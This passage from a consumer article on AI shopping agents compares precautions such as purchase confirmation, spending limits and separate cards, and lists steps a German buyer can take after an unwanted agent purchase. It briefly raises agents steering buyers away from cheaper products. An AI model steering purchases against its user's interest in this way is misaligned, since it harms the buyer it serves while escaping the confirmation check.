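American advice places tighter limits on the agent. AARP, which represents older Americans, calls guardrails essential in *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?*. Painter wants people to give AI read-only access, which is safer than requiring confirmation but means the agent can't buy anything. Read-only access doesn't solve the data problem, because the agent can still read data.

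Painter also argues that agents should verify the user's identity again after the first login. His company sells identity checks, so it would profit if shops and providers agreed. A second check would help if a criminal had taken over the buyer's account. It would not help with the size 43 order, which the agent placed for the right person. Which? has a milder interest, as it recommends its own product reviews and points out that they don't appear in chatbots.

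### What remains exposed

| Precaution | Wrong item | Overspending | Fake shop | Steering | Data use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming each purchase | Good, if the buyer reads the details | Good | Weak against a convincing copy | Weak | None |
| Limit per purchase | None | Stops single large orders | Caps each payment | None below the limit | None |
| Limit per month | None | Caps the total | Caps the total | None below the limit | None |
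| Limit per merchant, zero for unknown shops | None | Partial | Good | Weak, and may favour large shops | None |
| No login to the bank account | None | Protects the rest of the account | Protects the rest of the account | None | Hides bank statements |
| Separate card with a small balance | None | Caps card payments | Caps the loss | None | Little |

The last two columns are nearly empty because the rules restrict payments. If an agent passes over a cheaper pair of shoes, the confirmation screen doesn't show the cheaper pair, so the buyer has no reason to object. A spending limit can even hurt the buyer if a seller learns of it and raises the price.

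To protect themselves against steering, buyers have to act before they reach the confirmation screen. They can ask the agent for a table of alternatives with total prices, and check one other shop themselves. Downes also suggests searching for discount codes, since an agent may miss some of the sites that list them. These checks use up some of the time the agent saved, so they make sense for a large purchase such as a €900 washing machine, but hardly for toothpaste.

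A separate card for the agent hides the buyer's other payments, such as rent and medical bills, but the provider still knows what the agent bought and what the buyer told it. Guest checkout reduces the data that the shop stores but doesn't affect what the provider keeps. The more effective ways to protect data are to leave email and calendar access off, tell the agent only what the purchase requires, and delete stored preferences it no longer needs.

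### What to do after an unwanted purchase

The order of the steps matters, since some rights expire quickly and some evidence is easy to delete. For a buyer in Germany, a sensible sequence is:

1. **Call the bank first if fraud is possible.** This applies if the shop looks fake or more payments are appearing. The bank can block the card, as can the German emergency number 116 116. In a simple mix-up with a real shop, this step isn't necessary.
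2. **Stop the agent.** Switch off automatic purchases, remove the payment method and revoke the agent's access to shop accounts. If a stranger may have used the account, change the password as well.
3. **Save the evidence.** Take screenshots of the original instruction, the approval screen, the order, the seller's page and the payment. Don't clear the chat history, even if the agent offers to forget the task.
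4. **Contact the shop.** Ask it to cancel before it sends the goods. If that fails, use the right of withdrawal within 14 days. For a hotel room, meal or flight, where that right usually doesn't exist, call at once and also declare in writing that you are rescinding the order because of an error, if the agent departed from your instruction.
5. **Return the goods** and keep the proof of postage.
6. **Dispute the payment in writing** if it was unauthorised, if nothing arrived or if the shop keeps the refund. Tell the bank truthfully that an agent placed the order and what it was allowed to do.
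7. **Claim any remaining loss from the agent's provider.** Attach the instruction and the order, and request a copy of the personal data it holds about the purchase.
8. **Report a fake shop** to the police and to the agent's provider, which can remove the site from its results. If the shop or provider refuses to pay, a consumer advice centre can help assess the claim.
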